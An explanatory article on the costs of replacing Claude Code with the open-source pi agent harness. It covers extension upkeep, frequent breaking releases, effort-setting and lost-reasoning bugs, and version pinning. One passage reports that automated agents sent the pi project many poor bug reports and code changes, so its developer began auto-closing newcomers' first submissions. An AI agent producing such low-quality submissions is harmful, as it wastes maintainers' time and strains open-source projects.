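Users who replace Claude Code also have to replace any features they need that the new harness lacks. *The irrational effectiveness of the Pi harness* gives a favorable account of using pi every day for a month, with extensions written or adapted for web search and subagents and another installed for MCP. Pi can write such extensions itself, so the initial work may take little time, but the user still has to review the code and fix it when changes to pi break it.

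pi changes often. Earendil released versions 1.6.0, 1.6.1 and 1.7.0 within eight days in November 2026, and Releasebot lists breaking changes in all three. Version 1.6.0 could break extensions that alter the display. It also changed the default OpenAI model and the meaning of some file-search patterns. A user who updated without reading the notes could have had a different model searching different files.

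A replacement harness can also have the same kinds of bugs as the vendor's. Before version 1.6.1, pi started GPT-6 requests through OpenAI's Codex service at medium effort, whatever level the user had chosen. The same release fixed a bug that made GPT-6.2 lose earlier reasoning after a connection expired. In the spring, Claude Code users had similar problems with both effort settings and lost reasoning. Because pi's code and release notes are public, such bugs are easier to investigate if someone looks for them.

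The developers of an independent harness may have limited time to fix problems. After OpenClaw adopted pi, automated agents sent the pi project many poor bug reports and code changes. Its developer, Zechner, began to close each newcomer's first code submission automatically and ask for a short explanation in the person's own words. He also occasionally closes the bug tracker when he needs a break. A company that depends on pi should have someone who can fix urgent problems in its own copy.

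Frequent updates do not necessarily make an agent better. A study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, cited by Liu and Han, found that 35 consecutive releases of one harness, with the model fixed, brought no significant improvement in success but nearly doubled token use. In Liu and Han's own test, a year-old version of Claude Code came within one task of the newer version with Opus 5. That test had only 45 tasks, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

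Users should therefore pin pi as they would Claude Code. The command `npm install -g @earendil-works/pi-coding-agent@1.7.0` installs version 1.7.0. A team should also record the same details as for Claude Code, with AGENTS.md in place of CLAUDE.md. A pinned copy will still need updates for security fixes. Version 1.6.0, for example, updated a networking library because of six security advisories.
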